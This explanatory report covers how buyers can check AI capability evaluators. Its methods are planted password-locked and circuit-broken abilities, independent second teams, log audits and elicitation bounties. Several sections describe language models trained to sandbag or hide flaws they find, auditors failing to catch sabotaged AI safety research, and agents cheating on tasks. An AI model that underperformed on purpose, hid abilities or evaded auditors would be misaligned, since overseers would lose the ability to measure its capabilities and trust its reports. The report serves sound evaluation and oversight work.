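An evaluator with good access and enough time can search thoroughly but may still stop early, and most of what a buyer knows about the search comes from the evaluator's own report. To get evidence that doesn't rely on the evaluator's word, the buyer can hide abilities in a test model and count how many the evaluator finds, pay a second team to repeat the search, or have someone else inspect the logs.

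### Hiding an ability in a model

A planted capability is an ability that someone has deliberately hidden in a test model. Since the buyer knows it is there, an evaluator who doesn't find it hasn't searched well enough.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, describe one way to check whether an evaluator tried hard enough. They fine-tune a capable model to answer well when a password appears in the prompt and to copy a much weaker model's answers when it doesn't. The model looks less capable to anyone without the password, but anyone who has it can confirm that the ability is still there.

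Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the hidden abilities without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example often restored most of the missing performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. They suggest that a whole program gives the model more to learn from than a single-letter answer and is harder to memorise. Fine-tuning worked less well when the examples were often wrong or the model couldn't imitate them.

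Hofstätter and colleagues built two kinds of test model for *The Elicitation Game* (2025). One was password-locked. The other was "circuit-broken", meaning that training also disrupts the internal processing behind the hidden ability. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues tried several recovery methods on both kinds, using a base version of a Mistral model and a version trained to follow instructions. The table gives each method's accuracy.

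| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
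| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |

Worked examples did best on the password-locked models, but fine-tuning recovered about twice as much as worked examples did on the circuit-broken base model. An evaluator who relied on either method alone would have badly underestimated at least one model. Fine-tuning probably did poorly on the password-locked models because it had only a few examples to learn from. A buyer should hide abilities in more than one way, so that an evaluator can't pass with a single technique.

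Evaluators find it easier to remove deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, than to recognise it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave testers five models, two of which were sandbagging. In 160 hours, without permission to train the models, the testers classified only one correctly and accused all three honest models of sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train, they classified two correctly. Fine-tuning on one correct example restored full performance in both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the honest ones too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The buyer should therefore score evaluators on how much performance they recover, not on whether they can explain why it was missing.

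### What eight finds out of ten show

Suppose the buyer hides ten abilities and the evaluator finds eight. The evaluator's recall, the share of hidden abilities found, is 80%, but with only ten abilities, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 44% to 97%.

That range matters when the buyer interprets a null result on the real model. In the earlier fee example, the chance of a dangerous ability was 30% before the test. A null result lowers that chance to about 8% if the evaluator's recall is 80%, to 19% if it is 44%, and to 1% if it is 97%. Even an evaluator who finds all ten has shown only that their recall is probably above 69%.

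Using more plants narrows the range. If an evaluator finds 40 out of 50, the interval is about 66% to 90%. Few buyers could afford 50 plants in one test, but a fund could combine an evaluator's results from several contracts. Airports have a similar problem when they test screeners with software that adds images of prohibited items to X-ray pictures of luggage. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling the results and using a large, representative library of items before judging an individual screener.

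The interval also assumes that the evaluator finds each planted ability independently, which may be wrong. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training a model to show one hidden ability could unlock others, even those behind different passwords, so one lucky training run might recover all ten. Spreading the planted abilities over several copies of the model reduces this problem.

When a buyer plants password-locked abilities in a model to test an evaluator, using one at a time keeps one plant from distracting the evaluator from another. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026), an AI auditor checked records of trading agents for planted rule violations. It caught the violation 93% of the time when that was the only defect in the record, and 30% of the time when there was a second. The first version of the study's answer key was faulty, so a buyer should check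 beforehand that each password unlocks its planted ability. The buyer should also treat an unexpected find as a possible real ability until someone has checked it.

### Paying for planted finds

Planted abilities allow the buyer to reward effort without rewarding any particular conclusion about the real model. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) designed a similar scheme for online workers who label data. They mix questions with known answers at random among the real ones, and base workers' pay on the known questions. Workers can't tell which questions count, so they have a reason to be careful with all of them. A correct answer multiplies the payment, skipping a question leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer cuts it to the minimum. In experiments with more than 900 worker-task pairs, error rates fell significantly for the same money or less.

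In a capability test, the buyer could send the evaluator several models under code names. One would be the model awaiting release, and the others would be copies with hidden abilities planted in them. The evaluator would report on all of them before anyone opened the list of planted abilities. It would then receive, say, $5,000 for each planted ability it had found. Its pay would not depend on what it reported about the real model.

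In the earlier fee calculation, a finder's fee had to be about $199,000 before 75 hours of searching paid off, partly because the capability had only a 30% chance of existing. If the buyer instead plants an ability in one of two models that look alike, a bonus of about $105,000 is enough to get 75 hours of searching on each. (That includes $15,000 to offset the risk that searching the real model turns up something that loses the evaluator future business.) The buyer pays more on average, roughly $80,000 a test instead of $47,000, because the planted ability is always there to be found. But the bonus motivates even an evaluator who thinks the real model is almost certainly harmless.

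This check works only if the evaluator doesn't know which model is which. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that forensic analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested, which may inflate their measured accuracy. The Houston crime laboratory therefore mixes disguised test cases into its analysts' ordinary work. In *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) explain that staff first studied how evidence reaches each section so that the test cases would look real.

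A retrained model may have odd behaviors that reveal the retraining. Taylor and colleagues let the model builders also add harmless quirks, such as too many double negatives, to honest models. A buyer could include a copy with quirks but no hidden ability. The developer has to do the retraining or let someone else do it, so a neutral person should choose the hidden abilities and keep the passwords.

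The buyer also has to stop evaluators from listing every ability they can think of. A planted ability should count as found only if the evaluator shows the model performing nearly as well as it does with the password. Fines for false claims should apply only to the test copies, because fining false claims about the real model would again tie pay to what the evaluator says about that model. A bonus for finding planted abilities is consistent with the purpose of the AI Evaluator Forum's rule against rewards for findings, but someone who reads the rule strictly might still object, so the report should disclose the bonus.

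### Whether planted abilities resemble natural ones

Finding most of the planted abilities is reassuring only if natural abilities are about as easy to find, and experience with software bugs suggests that they may be harder. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022), Bundt, Fasano and colleagues ran eight automatic bug-finding tools on 20 targets, using more than 80 years of processor time. The tools found many of the planted bugs but none of the 50 natural ones. One likely reason is that planted bugs tended to lie close to the main path through a program, where the tools spent most of their time.

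Password-locked abilities may be too easy to recover for a similar reason. The model already has the complete skill, and a good example or two can be enough to bring it out. When under-elicitation occurs naturally, the cause is often different, such as a missing debugger or a scaffold that loses track of a long task, so an evaluator could recover every locked ability by fine-tuning and still be poor at building tools.

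Some planted abilities are harder to elicit than most natural ones, because their makers train the model to resist. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built to identify hard-to-find security flaws during its private reasoning and then leave them out of its answers. It kept doing so through ten rounds of questioning and was more resistant to retraining than a password-locked model. An evaluator who fails on such a model may still be good at testing one that isn't hiding anything.

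A buyer can use plants of varying difficulty and report what share of each kind the evaluator finds. To test tool-building, the buyer could add an older model whose score other teams raised a great deal with better scaffolds, and measure how much of that improvement the evaluator achieves. The evaluator might recognise the model and look up the published method, so this works best with unpublished results.

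### What a second team adds

Having a second team search the real model checks the first team's work more directly than a planted ability does. The second team needs the same access and budget as the first, and neither team should see the other's notes until both have filed their reports.

If both teams find several abilities, the overlap gives an estimate of how many they both missed. The method is called capture-recapture and comes from ecology, where researchers mark the animals they catch, release them, and count the marked ones in the next catch. Suppose the first team finds 12 dangerous abilities and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found 6 of the first team's 12, or half. If it also found half of all the abilities there are, its 10 finds imply a total of 20. As a formula, the total is

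*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the two teams' finds and *m* is the overlap. Between them, the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different abilities, so they missed about 4.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. An adjusted formula adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, which gives 13 × 11 / 7 − 1, or about 19, with a standard error of about 3. A 95% interval for the total runs from 16, the number the teams have already found, to about 25, so they may have missed anywhere from none to about nine.

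*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, which used the adjusted formula to count infections from two databases, lists the conditions for a sound estimate. The population must be well defined, the records must be matchable, the sources must be independent, and every case must have the same chance of appearing in each source. For a capability test, both teams therefore need the same version of the model and the same scope. The buyer must also define what counts as one ability before the search starts, because a team that splits one skill into three changes the estimate.

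Two AI evaluation teams are unlikely to be independent. They read the same papers, use similar tools and may have trained together. Suppose the model has 30 dangerous abilities, but 10 of them appear only with a kind of scaffold that neither team thinks of building. If one team finds 12 of the other 20 and the second independently finds 10, they can expect to have 6 in common. The formula still gives a total of 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so the buyer thinks they missed 4 abilities when they missed 14.

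The formula can also underestimate the total when some abilities are harder to find than others, even if each team has some chance of finding every one. Suppose there are 10 easy abilities that each team has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones that each has a 10% chance of finding. Each team finds about 11 abilities, with about 8 in common, nearly all of them easy. Together they find about 14 of the 30, but the formula estimates the total at about 15, so they seem to have missed only one ability when they have missed about 16. A large overlap can mean that both teams searched thoroughly, or only that both found the easy abilities.

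These estimates also come out too low in other fields. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* warns that this happens when cases in one source are more likely than other cases to appear in the second, and advises using at least three sources. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* compared estimates with real data on software defects and found that the estimates tended to be too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors. Most buyers won't pay for four teams, so they should treat the estimate as a minimum.

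An experiment on AI research suggests how large shared blind spots can be. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had an expert carry out 10 research projects honestly, then plant 33 flaws in 12 sabotaged reruns. On average, between four and five auditors looked for each flaw, and each auditor fully identified it 17% of the time. If all the flaws had been equally hard to find and the auditors had missed them independently, the group would have fully identified nearly 60% of them. It fully identified 42%, and no human auditor even partly identified 16 of the 33.

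The overlap formula doesn't help when both teams find nothing, as will often happen, but the second search still lowers the remaining risk. In the earlier example, 75 hours of unsuccessful searching left a 9% chance that the capability existed, and an independent second search of the same quality would reduce it to about 2%. Another 75 hours from the first team could in theory reduce it as much, but people run out of ideas, so the reason to hire a second team is that it will try something else. *What Lies Beyond Perception* similarly proves that adding a monitor sharpens an evaluation only if it can draw a distinction that the existing monitors can't. A buyer should therefore choose a second team with different tools and a different background, even if it is slightly less skilled than another candidate.

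### What to look for in the logs

Published reports seldom include enough detail to judge how hard the evaluator tried. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports on advanced AI from 2023 to early 2025, giving up to 2 points for each kind of information. The reports averaged 0.35 for describing access and resources, and 0.15 for explaining how evaluators were chosen and paid. A buyer who wants these details has to require the logs in the contract.

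The inspector should first check how the evaluator spent its time. Timestamps show when people worked on the model and when they last tried something new. If an evaluator bills for 480 hours but made its last real change to the scaffold on the third day, it probably spent the remaining hours repeating earlier attempts. The inspector can confirm how many tokens the evaluator used from the developer's own usage records, which the evaluator can't edit.

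The inspector should next compare the methods the evaluator tried with those the contract allowed, and look at how seriously they tried each one. In Shenoy and colleagues' experiment, the saboteur ignored an option to write the start of the model's answers, and so wrongly concluded that a technique didn't work. The saboteur also trained one model on 10,000 examples, down from 20,000 in the honest version, which weakened the effect. Both choices would look reasonable in a list of methods, but in a capability test they would be under-elicitation.

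Then the inspector should read a random sample of the failed attempts. If all 30 failures in a sample have convincing explanations, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in ten of all the failures lack one. Some failures have nothing to do with the model. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 hacking runs in which the test software didn't retry when Claude's servers were overloaded, so the results understated how often the model could finish. The researchers first mistook such errors for failures by the models and had to reclassify them. Logs should record server errors separately from the model's own failures.

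An inspector will still miss a lot. Shenoy and colleagues' 25 auditors had the full research records, AI assistance and permission to run their own experiments, but only 90 minutes per run. Given one sabotaged and one honest run, they would have rated the sabotaged one as more suspicious 59% of the time, barely better than guessing. For the two attacks that the saboteur expected to be hardest to catch, no human or AI auditor identified any of the flaws.

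Ordinary laziness should be easier to spot than expert sabotage, because an evaluator who stopped early leaves gaps in the record and usually hasn't planned how to disguise them. AI inspectors can help too. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the flaws without running any experiments, although the sample was too small to be sure that it does better than people. Humans and AI models caught different flaws, so a buyer should use both. The buyer shouldn't ask a model to inspect the logs of its own test.

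### Choosing between the checks

The costs below are guesses, based on the earlier figure of $200 an hour for staff time. They leave out computing.

| Check | Rough cost | How someone could game it | What the buyer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten planted abilities | $30,000 for 150 hours of preparation, plus the evaluator's time and any bonus | The evaluator recognises the altered copies, or learns one trick that unlocks them all. The developer leaks the list. | Use decoys, change the hiding methods each time, and let a neutral person choose the plants |
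| Second team | $96,000 for 480 hours | The teams share notes, or the second repeats the first team's methods and agrees with its conclusion. | Keep the teams apart and require methods that differ |
| Log inspection | $8,000 for 40 hours | The evaluator pads the hours, runs trivial variations, or invents explanations afterwards. | Compare the logs with the developer's usage records and require explanations within a day of each failure |

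Inspecting the logs is cheap enough to do for every test, and it can confirm whether the evaluator met the stopping rule in the contract. Planted abilities cost more but are the only direct measure of the evaluator's skill, so they make most sense for an evaluator who will do several tests. A second team is worth paying for when a null result would decide whether a developer releases a model with fewer safeguards.

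A fund that can't afford to repeat every test could choose some at random, as the Gujarat researchers did with pollution readings, and not tell evaluators which ones until they have reported. The second team will sometimes get a different result through luck, so one missed ability doesn't prove that the first team was careless. The fund has a much stronger case for carelessness if the second team succeeds with a standard technique that the first never tried. An open competition can extend the search to people whom neither team would have thought to hire.

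## Running a bounty for higher capability

An elicitation bounty is a prize for outsiders who get a model to perform better on a task than anyone has shown before. The buyer offers it alongside the main evaluator's fixed fee. Bounties for defeating safeguards, such as the $300,000 contest described in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), instead reward finding a way past the model's refusals.

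Few people have tried elicitation bounties, so most of the evidence comes from software companies that pay outsiders to report security flaws and from research on prize contests.

### What bug bounties show

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) covers three years of bounties for two web browsers. The daily costs come from SecurityWeek's report on the study, *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts*.

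| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total paid | $580,000 | $570,000 |
| Number of bounties | 501 | 190 |
| Average bounty | about $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Share of patched flaws that came from the bounty programme | 28% | 24% |
| Cost per day | $485 | $658 |

Google paid 371 bounties for flaws in released versions of Chrome for about $500 a day, roughly the cost of one developer on a browser security team. Its most productive in-house researcher found 263 flaws. The bounty figure seems to cover only the rewards, not the staff who read the reports, so the advantage was probably smaller than it looks. Sridhar and Ng (2021) also concluded that bounties are cost-effective, using a large data set from HackerOne, which runs bounties for other firms and employed one of the two researchers.

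Bounties are cheap partly because most bounty hunters earn very little. Finifter and colleagues found that the typical winner had received a single reward, and that hunting usually paid less than a full-time job. The buyer gets a lot of unpaid searching but can't count on any particular person to do it.

Higher rewards bring in more of the bugs that are hard to find, but not many more bugs overall. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) studied what happened after Google raised its rewards in July 2024. The maximum for the most sensitive targets rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while the lowest tier stayed the same. Across all tiers, doubling the average reward was associated with only about 20% more bugs. But Google received 20 top-tier bugs in the six months after the change, compared with six in the 18 months before. For top-tier bugs, each 1% increase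 in the average reward was associated with about 7% more bugs found.

That last figure is very uncertain because it starts from six bugs. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 32%. Google also launched a separate programme for its cloud products that October, which may have attracted attention of its own. Still, two comparable Google programmes that did not change their rewards saw no significant increase. Some of the extra top-tier bugs came from experienced hunters who had turned to harder targets, and others from a small number of very productive newcomers. A large prize for the hardest result therefore seems a better use of money than many small ones. OpenAI has also raised its top reward for finding flaws in its own security, to $172,000 with bonuses, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

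Bounties also yield fewer discoveries over time. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) analysed 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Most discoveries came within weeks of a programme's launch, and after that the rate fell roughly in proportion to time to the power of −0.4. At that pace, when a programme has run ten times as long, its discovery rate is about 40% of what it was.

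Hunters have good reason to leave a programme, because later bugs pay more but the chance of finding another falls faster than the reward rises. By Maillart and colleagues' measure, a hunter's expected payoff at the tenth find in one programme is about a third of what it was at the first. Hunters who spread their work across programmes do better as they go on, and each new launch reduced reports to the existing programmes by about one a month. Maillart and colleagues conclude that each person soon uses up the bugs their particular skills can find, so organisers should keep recruiting new hunters instead of trying to keep old ones. A programme with twice as many hunters had slightly more than twice as many bugs, although this may be because programmes with plenty of bugs attract more hunters.

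The obvious time to run a capability bounty is soon after a new model becomes available. Six to eight weeks would probably be long enough to find most of what a longer bounty would.

The main burden of running a bounty is sorting the good reports from the bad. Wang and colleagues note that most reports to Google lead to no bug, and that the vast majority of newcomers never find one. ZCG, which funds work on the Zcash cryptocurrency, closed its bounty because staff had to review every report carefully, including the many useless ones, which took scarce engineers away from fixing things. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, stopped taking submissions in spring 2026. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* (2026) quotes HackerOne as saying that AI was increasing discoveries. The programme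 had spent 80% of its money on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them, and that balance no longer made sense.

### Where a capability differs from a bug

A bounty for higher capability differs from a bug bounty because capability is a matter of degree, whereas a company can confirm a bug, fix it and never pay for it again. If the main evaluator scored 40% on a set of hacking tasks and an entrant scores 46%, the buyer has to work out whether the gain comes from a better method, a bigger computing budget or luck. Two entrants can also reach the same score in different ways, and a third may score higher by combining their methods.

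In *AI Safety Bounties*, Rethink Priorities expects bounties to help AI safety less than they have helped computer security, because AI systems are harder to repair quickly. A developer that learns of a better scaffold can strengthen its safeguards or delay a release, but it can't stop the scaffold from working for someone who has stolen the weights.

An elicitation bounty is more like a design competition than a bug bounty, because the buyer wants the single best performance. The other entries matter mainly as evidence of how hard that performance was to reach. In a bug bounty, the software company benefits from every bug reported.

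### How many entrants to want

Suppose that teams trying to get the highest score from the same model would score 40% on average, and that their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points. The best score would average about 49% with five teams and about 55% with twenty, even though the average team would still score 40%.

The gain from adding teams depends on how much their scores differ. If every team scored within a point or two of 40%, twenty teams would be a waste of money. The gain also shrinks if the teams share the same ideas, and each team may try less hard as rivals multiply, because its chance of winning falls. In the last column below, each added rival lowers every team's score by 0.3 points, an invented figure.

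| Number of teams | Expected best, independent teams | If half the variation is common to all teams | If each rival also lowers independent teams' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 49% | 47% | 48% |
| 20 | 55% | 51% | 49% |
| 50 | 58% | 53% | 43% |

With these numbers, going from five teams to twenty is worthwhile only if each extra rival lowers everyone's score by less than about 0.38 points. *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) first combined the two effects in one model. Before that, economists had mostly advised organisers to restrict entry, and in some models the ideal number of competitors was two.

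Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) measured both effects in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, using records from TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to write algorithms. TopCoder divided the entrants in each event into groups of up to 20, gave every group the same problems and 75 minutes, and ranked people within their own group. Group sizes varied mainly because some people who had signed up didn't appear, so the researchers could compare larger and smaller groups working on the same problem, 9,661 times.

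The average score was 283, and each extra rival lowered it by about 5 points. The top score fell by less than one point with each extra rival, which is indistinguishable from no change. So the extra chance of an outstanding entry roughly made up for the loss of effort.

The effect of extra rivals depended heavily on the kind of problem. Each one lowered the top score by about 5 points on problems from a single field, such as simple mathematics, but raised it by about 2 points on problems that combined several fields, where nobody knew beforehand which approach would work. Elicitation for a hacking test probably belongs with the combined problems, because it draws on network security, programming and experience with language models. Running a fixed list of multiple-choice questions doesn't combine fields in this way, so a buyer has little reason to open it to a crowd.

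Nearly all the groups had between 15 and 20 members, so the study doesn't show whether three entrants are better than fifty. The contests also lasted just over an hour. In a bounty that lasts weeks, a discouraged entrant can give up altogether, which may make the loss of effort larger. But Korpeoglu (2015) argues that earlier theory missed a way in which rivals increase effort. With more entrants, the runner-up is likely to be better, so anyone who wants to win has to do more. That makes open entry the right choice more often than economists had thought.

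Only about a third of TopCoder's contests offered cash prizes, and the company's managers saw little difference in performance between those and the rest. Programmers cared about their public ranking, which some employers look at when they hire.

### Two hacking contests for AI agents

Petrov and Volkov's study is the closest thing to a trial of an elicitation bounty. In March 2025 they opened two capture-the-flag contests to AI agents, which competed against human teams. They held both with Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises. An outside agent called CAI did best among the AI entrants in both contests.

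| | AI vs. Humans | Cyber Apocalypse |
|---|---|---|
| Teams registered | 403 | 8,129 |
| Teams that solved at least one challenge | 158 | 3,994 |
| Challenges | 20 | 62 |
| Best outside agent | 19 solved, 20th place | 20 solved, 859th place |
| Best agent run by Palisade Research | 19 solved, 21st place | 5 solved, 2,496th place |

Petrov and Volkov describe CAI's placings as the top 5% and top 10% of teams, but many registered teams never solved anything. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, CAI placed in the top 13% and top 21%.

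The organisers chose challenges for the first contest that they expected one of their older agents to solve about half the time, but four of the seven agents solved 19 out of 20. That was a useful surprise, but it doesn't show that outsiders found more capability than the organisers could have. Palisade had entered Anthropic's Claude Code with little more than a suitable prompt, and it solved as many challenges as the best outsider.

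The second contest is better evidence for inviting outsiders. About two-thirds of its challenges required an agent to interact with another machine over a network, and Palisade's agents weren't built for that. They solved 5, 3 and 2 of the 62 challenges. Anyone who had only those results would have concluded only that the models could solve at least 5, when another team had already solved 20. A good in-house team might have noticed the missing connection and fixed it, but teams on a deadline tend to leave such oversights in place, and it took only one outside team to expose this one.

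Petrov and Volkov conclude that elicitation bounties could show governments and developers quickly and cheaply what models can do. They suggest paying for AI divisions at some of the hundreds of hacking contests already held each year. The real cost is higher than the $7,500 prize fund suggests. The 500 hours that CAI's makers spent on their agent would cost $100,000 at the $200 an hour used earlier. Hack The Box also supplied the challenges, and Palisade's staff organised everything. The entrants bore most of the real cost, and they may not do so again for a buyer who keeps the results secret.

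Recruiting was difficult too. Petrov and Volkov invited nine start-ups that build hacking agents, hoping they would want the publicity, but none accepted. CAI's makers and several individuals came forward without an invitation. Participation was also low in a 2026 contest for software agents that handle problems such as wildfires and ride-sharing. Patino and Redder (2026) report in *Second MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2026* that eight teams registered and one submitted an entry.

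Later contests have shown how quickly a set of challenges becomes too easy. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that its system, CAI, beat 154 other teams to a $50,000 prize by solving 41 of 45 challenges. The paper describes contests of separate puzzles as solved and recommends ones in which teams attack and defend live systems. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) tested 12 combinations of agent design and model on a contest's new challenges. The best would have come second among the top ten human teams, and it cost $96.32 in model fees.

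In the same experiment, scores varied sharply between agent designs when the model was strong, and the best designs combined long-range planning with good support for interactive tools. With weaker models, all the designs did about equally badly. Bounty entrants' results should therefore differ more on a strong new model than on an old or small one, and the bounty should find more untapped capability in the strong model.

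Petrov and Volkov also like contests because officials understand a placing among human teams more easily than a benchmark score. That advantage is fading, because many human players now use AI. In *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), a challenge designer reports that senior players have refused to compete unless organisers ban AI. A buyer who wants a human comparison would need a supervised division without AI.

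No developer or government seems to have run an open bounty in 2026 for raising a model's score on a dangerous capability. AISI came close with an earlier programme that offered to license outsiders' scaffolds to test the full extent of models' abilities. The programme drew more interest than AISI had expected. There is also some evidence from outside contests, where, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, third parties have reportedly used scaffolds to get better hacking performance from some models than pre-release tests had shown.

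### What METR learned from buying test tasks

A bounty needs good tasks as well as good entrants, and METR has tried buying tasks from the public. It offered $300 for each hour a professional would need to complete a task, so a ten-hour task earned about $3,000. METR paid more than $100,000 in total.

Paying by length gives people a reason to make tasks long, so METR estimated the times itself. It didn't count hours spent waiting for a computer to finish, and it could pay less for repeated steps or untested parts. It could also add a bonus of up to 50% for an especially good task. These rules work for test-writing because METR could judge each task before paying. They would be harder to apply to elicitation, where the buyer can infer little about what an entrant found from the hours the entrant spent.

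METR's *Quality Assurance* guide explains that the first version of a task often isn't a valid test. A missing file may make the task impossible, or a loophole may let an agent cheat. METR therefore usually required a trial by a skilled person who hadn't written the task and knew nothing about the intended solution. The author and tester could split the bounty as they liked, which saved METR from negotiating with both. But the tester earned money only if METR accepted the task, and so had a reason to overlook its faults. An elicitation bounty should pay testers separately.

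Human trials can also mislead about how long tasks take. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025), whose author sold METR one task, questions the times that METR got from its human testers. Testers could drop a task when they were stuck, most stopped at eight hours, and METR averaged only the successful attempts, all of which would tend to make hard tasks look shorter than they are. A buyer who ties a prize to "tasks that take an expert ten hours" could therefore pay for something easier or harder than intended, so tying it to a score on a particular set of tasks is safer.

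METR stopped accepting submissions in November 2024. Its *Pausing the Bounty* calls the pause indefinite and gives no reason, but says METR still wants ideas and would like to hire people to develop tasks under contract. METR may have paused the bounty because checking and repairing strangers' tasks took more work than commissioning tasks from people it knew, but that is a guess.

### How to run the bounty

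An organiser who isn't the developer should run the bounty and decide who has won, because the developer may prefer that nobody does. The process could go like this:

1. **Set the baseline.** The main evaluator finishes its work first. The organiser then runs the evaluator's best set-up under the same computing limits that entrants will have, so that nobody wins merely by spending more.
2. **Prepare the tasks.** Someone who didn't write them tries each one. The organiser gives entrants a practice set and keeps two further sets hidden, one for scoring and one for checking.
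3. **Publish the rules.** These name the exact version of the model, the budget per attempt, the tools and fine-tuning allowed, and the scores that earn a prize.
4. **Collect software, not answers.** Entrants hand in their scaffold, and the organiser runs it on the hidden tasks. This prevents a person from helping along the way, and it keeps the tasks private.
5. **Limit the number of tries.** Each team gets two or three scored runs. With unlimited runs, a team could adjust its scaffold to the hidden tasks just by watching its score.
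6. **Rerun the apparent winners** on the second hidden set.
7. **Read the transcripts.** A run doesn't count if the model found the answer online, recalled a published solution, or tampered with the scoring.
8. **Replicate** the result independently before paying, as with any finder's fee.

The more entrants there are, the more the organiser needs the second hidden set. Suppose the baseline is 40%, the scoring set has 200 tasks, and twenty teams enter scaffolds that are no better than the baseline. On average, the best of them will score between 46% and 47% by luck alone. If the first prize requires 45%, there is roughly an 80% chance that at least one team will reach it. If a team must also reach 45% on 200 new tasks to win, the chance that any team does so by luck falls to about 14%. Setting the first prize at 50% would make a false win very unlikely.

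Checking for cheating matters just as much, since GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in METR's tests depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. Entrants compete on score, so a scaffold that encourages cheating will rank first unless somebody reads the transcripts. The organiser can also offer a small separate payment, perhaps $1,000, to anyone who reports a flaw in a task, so that entrants have less reason to hide the flaw and exploit it.

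Automatic scoring gives an elicitation bounty one advantage over a bug bounty, because handling a poor entry takes some computing rather than an engineer's afternoon. The organiser can use less computing by requiring a minimum score on the practice set before running an entry on the hidden sets.

Whether to share the main evaluator's scaffold with entrants is harder to decide. Sharing it saves them weeks of work, but then everyone starts from the same ideas. Suppose sharing raises the average score from 40% to 45% and cuts the standard deviation from 8 points to 5. The best score among five teams would rise from about 49% to 51%, while the best among twenty would fall from about 55% to 54%. An organiser who expects few entrants should therefore share the scaffold.

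### Setting the prizes

The prizes should go up in steps, with most of the money at the level that would change the buyer's decision. If the baseline is 40%, an organiser might offer $25,000 for the first team to reach 50%, $75,000 for 60%, and $200,000 for 75%. The steps give a team that reaches 50% a reason to submit the result and keep working.

A large prize buys less effort than its size suggests. If twenty equally good teams compete for $200,000 and are sure one of them will win, each can expect an average of $10,000, which covers 50 hours at $200 an hour. If they see only a 30% chance that anyone can reach the target, each can expect $3,000 and will work for 15 hours. A finder's fee for a hired evaluator has the same weakness. People who enter for the ranking or the experience will work longer, but the organiser can't count on them to enter.

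Maillart and colleagues describe a proposal by Ozment that may help a buyer who doesn't know how much to offer. The reward starts low and grows until someone claims it. For example, a bounty could begin at $20,000 and rise by $10,000 a week. Entrants who wait for a higher price risk losing the prize to a rival. The final price also gives the buyer a rough idea of how hard the result was to get. This works badly if only one team can win, because that team can wait without that risk.

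An unclaimed prize is reassuring only if people tried to win it. In the earlier fee example, 35 hours of unsuccessful searching by one team lowered the estimated chance that the model had a dangerous capability from 30% to 18%. The estimate falls below 3% if four teams independently search that hard and fail, but it stays at 30% if nobody searches, however large the prize. The organiser therefore needs to know how many teams made a serious attempt.

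The organiser could give the first twenty qualified teams free computing and $3,000 each for submitting a working scaffold and a log of what they tried, regardless of score. The payments would add $60,000 to the cost and should reduce the number of teams that register but never enter. Rethink Priorities estimated that a trial bounty for AI safety would cost between $50,000 and $500,000, plus one to six months of a manager's time. This design would fall within that price range.

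### Bounties on hazardous subjects

No developer will give hundreds of strangers a version of its model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, so an open bounty has to use the public version. To test hacking, the organiser can set artificial challenges that this version will attempt, although refusals may still lower the scores. Models with public weights avoid the problem because entrants can already modify them as they like. For other models, the organiser could hold a second round and give the non-refusing version to a few of the best teams after checking who they are.

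A biology competition needs to be closed from the start. OpenAI already restricts its biology bounty, which tests safeguards, to researchers whose applications it accepts, according to Pakistan Today's *Pakistani AI Researchers* (2026). An elicitation bounty could similarly check applicants' identity, employer and reasons for entering. It could use stand-in tasks that test the relevant skills without producing anything dangerous, and have a specialist approve them beforehand. Entrants would send their work only to the organiser, who would pass it to the developer and a government institute. The public would see the baseline, the winning score and the number of serious entrants, but not the method.

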